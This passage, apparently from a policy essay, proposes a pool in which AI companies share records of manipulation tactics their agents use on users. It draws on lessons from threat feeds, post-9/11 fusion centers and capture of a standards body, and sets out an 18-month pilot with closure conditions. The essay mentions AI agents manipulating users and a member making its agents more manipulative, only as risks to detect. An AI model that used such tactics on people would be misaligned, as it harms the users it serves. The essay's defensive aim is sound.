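People who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat feeds. The interviewees cared more about saving analysts' time than about missing threats, so they preferred small, selective feeds. One manager described phoning a customer at two in the morning about a critical alert that turned out to be false, and said this happened very often.

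A pool can detect this problem early by tracking how long members take to open warnings and how many they never open. The host should limit the number of warnings that ask for action, send background reading separately and remove expired records promptly. Kodituwakku and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with how feeds removed expired indicators.

### A blind spot that every member shares

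Quality checks can make a pool miss what its members set out to find. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was a group of over 4,000 volunteers who shared web domains used in pandemic scams. It checked submissions automatically against VirusTotal, which kept false alarms low. But Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found in *Helping hands* (2022) that the check often rejected domains that members had discovered themselves. Only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the domains on the final list were related to COVID-19.

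Those few COVID-related domains were the most valuable entries. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified only 25.1 percent of them when the coalition added them, compared with 58.4 percent of the whole list. The filter had favoured threats others had already found.

A manipulation pool would repeat this mistake if it accepted only tactics that a standard detector confirmed, or if every member used the same detector. The host should suspect a shared blind spot when complaints or outside researchers keep revealing tactics that every member missed. It should accept an unusual record if two human reviewers confirm it, and encourage members to build their own detectors from the descriptions.

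### From tactics to people

A body that collects warnings about threats may start collecting information about people. After the September 11 attacks, American states and cities set up "fusion centers" with federal support to share information about terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reported that federal reviewers had blocked nearly a third of the centers' draft reports because they lacked useful information or risked violating civil liberties. One draft concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. The Dutch banks' joint monitoring nearly expanded in a similar way.

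Pressure on an AI pool to collect information about individuals would probably come through reasonable requests. After a serious scam, a member might ask for a field for account names, and then the police might ask to search it. New fields, searches for individuals and more rejected drafts are signs of this drift. The pool's charter should list the permitted fields and require public notice and an independent panel's approval for any addition. The host should also publish the number of requests it receives for information about people.

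### Control by the largest members

Big companies can take over a body that is supposed to be neutral. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes America's model electrical code, voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe had recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel-pipe maker in the case was not immune from antitrust liability.

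A member could control a pool in less obvious ways, such as by getting embarrassing records delayed for a long time. The host should compare how it treats records about large and small members' agents. If it publishes 80 percent of the records about small members' agents but only 30 percent of those about the largest member's, an outside reviewer should read the rejected records. Each company should have one vote, however many staff it sends, and new members should wait several months before voting.

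### A pilot with an end date

A pilot can uncover many of these failures before the pool handles much real evidence. The figures below are suggestions. Members should agree on the final figures before the pilot starts so that nobody can lower the standard afterwards.

| Period | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Exercises on 80 invented sessions: 20 with tactics, 60 with harmless lookalikes | Members correctly match 15 of the 20 tactics and report no more than three lookalikes |
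| Months 4–6 | An outside team tries to identify the people behind 60 records | It identifies nobody |
| Months 7–18 | Live sharing of descriptions, with quarterly counts for five tactics | Half the warnings lead at least one recipient to change something |
| Month 18 | Independent review | The panel finds enough benefit to justify the risk |

The exercises need no user data. The host can give each member different sessions that use the same tactic in different words, and see whether they all recognise it. It should also plant a false record, send an urgent warning on a Friday evening, and withdraw a record to test whether the correction reaches everyone.

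For the second stage, the members should recruit volunteers who agree to use agents for real errands and to let strangers try to identify them. A successful attempt would expose only people who had accepted the risk. One member of the outside team should act as a supplier and have the supplier's records.

During live sharing, the host also needs to find out whether its warnings cause the changes that follow, since members might have found the same faults alone. It could choose 20 tactics that do little harm, pick ten at random to warn members about immediately, and hold back the other ten warnings for six weeks. Suppose that in those six weeks members deal with six of the ten tactics they were warned about and two of the other ten. The warnings probably helped, although with so few tactics the difference could be due to chance. The host should never delay an urgent warning for this experiment.

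The review date should be fixed, but legal protection for sharing should not expire on the same day. The protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 depend on Congress renewing them. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap kept the protections in place only until December 11. Companies that expect to lose protection may stop sharing before it ends. The pool's agreement should therefore continue to protect records shared in good faith even if the pool closes.

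The host should suspend sharing at once if anyone identifies a user from a released record, and resume only after an outside team has tested the repair. The pool should close for good if any of these things happens:

- a second user is identified after the repair;
- members insist on adding people's names to ordinary records;
- a member uses records to make its agents more manipulative, and the others cannot remove it;
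- fewer than one warning in ten leads to a change during the year of live sharing.

When the pool closes, the host should delete the records and ask members to confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies. Members could keep the repairs they made to their agents. The host should publish the pilot's results, including the failures, for anyone who wants to try again.
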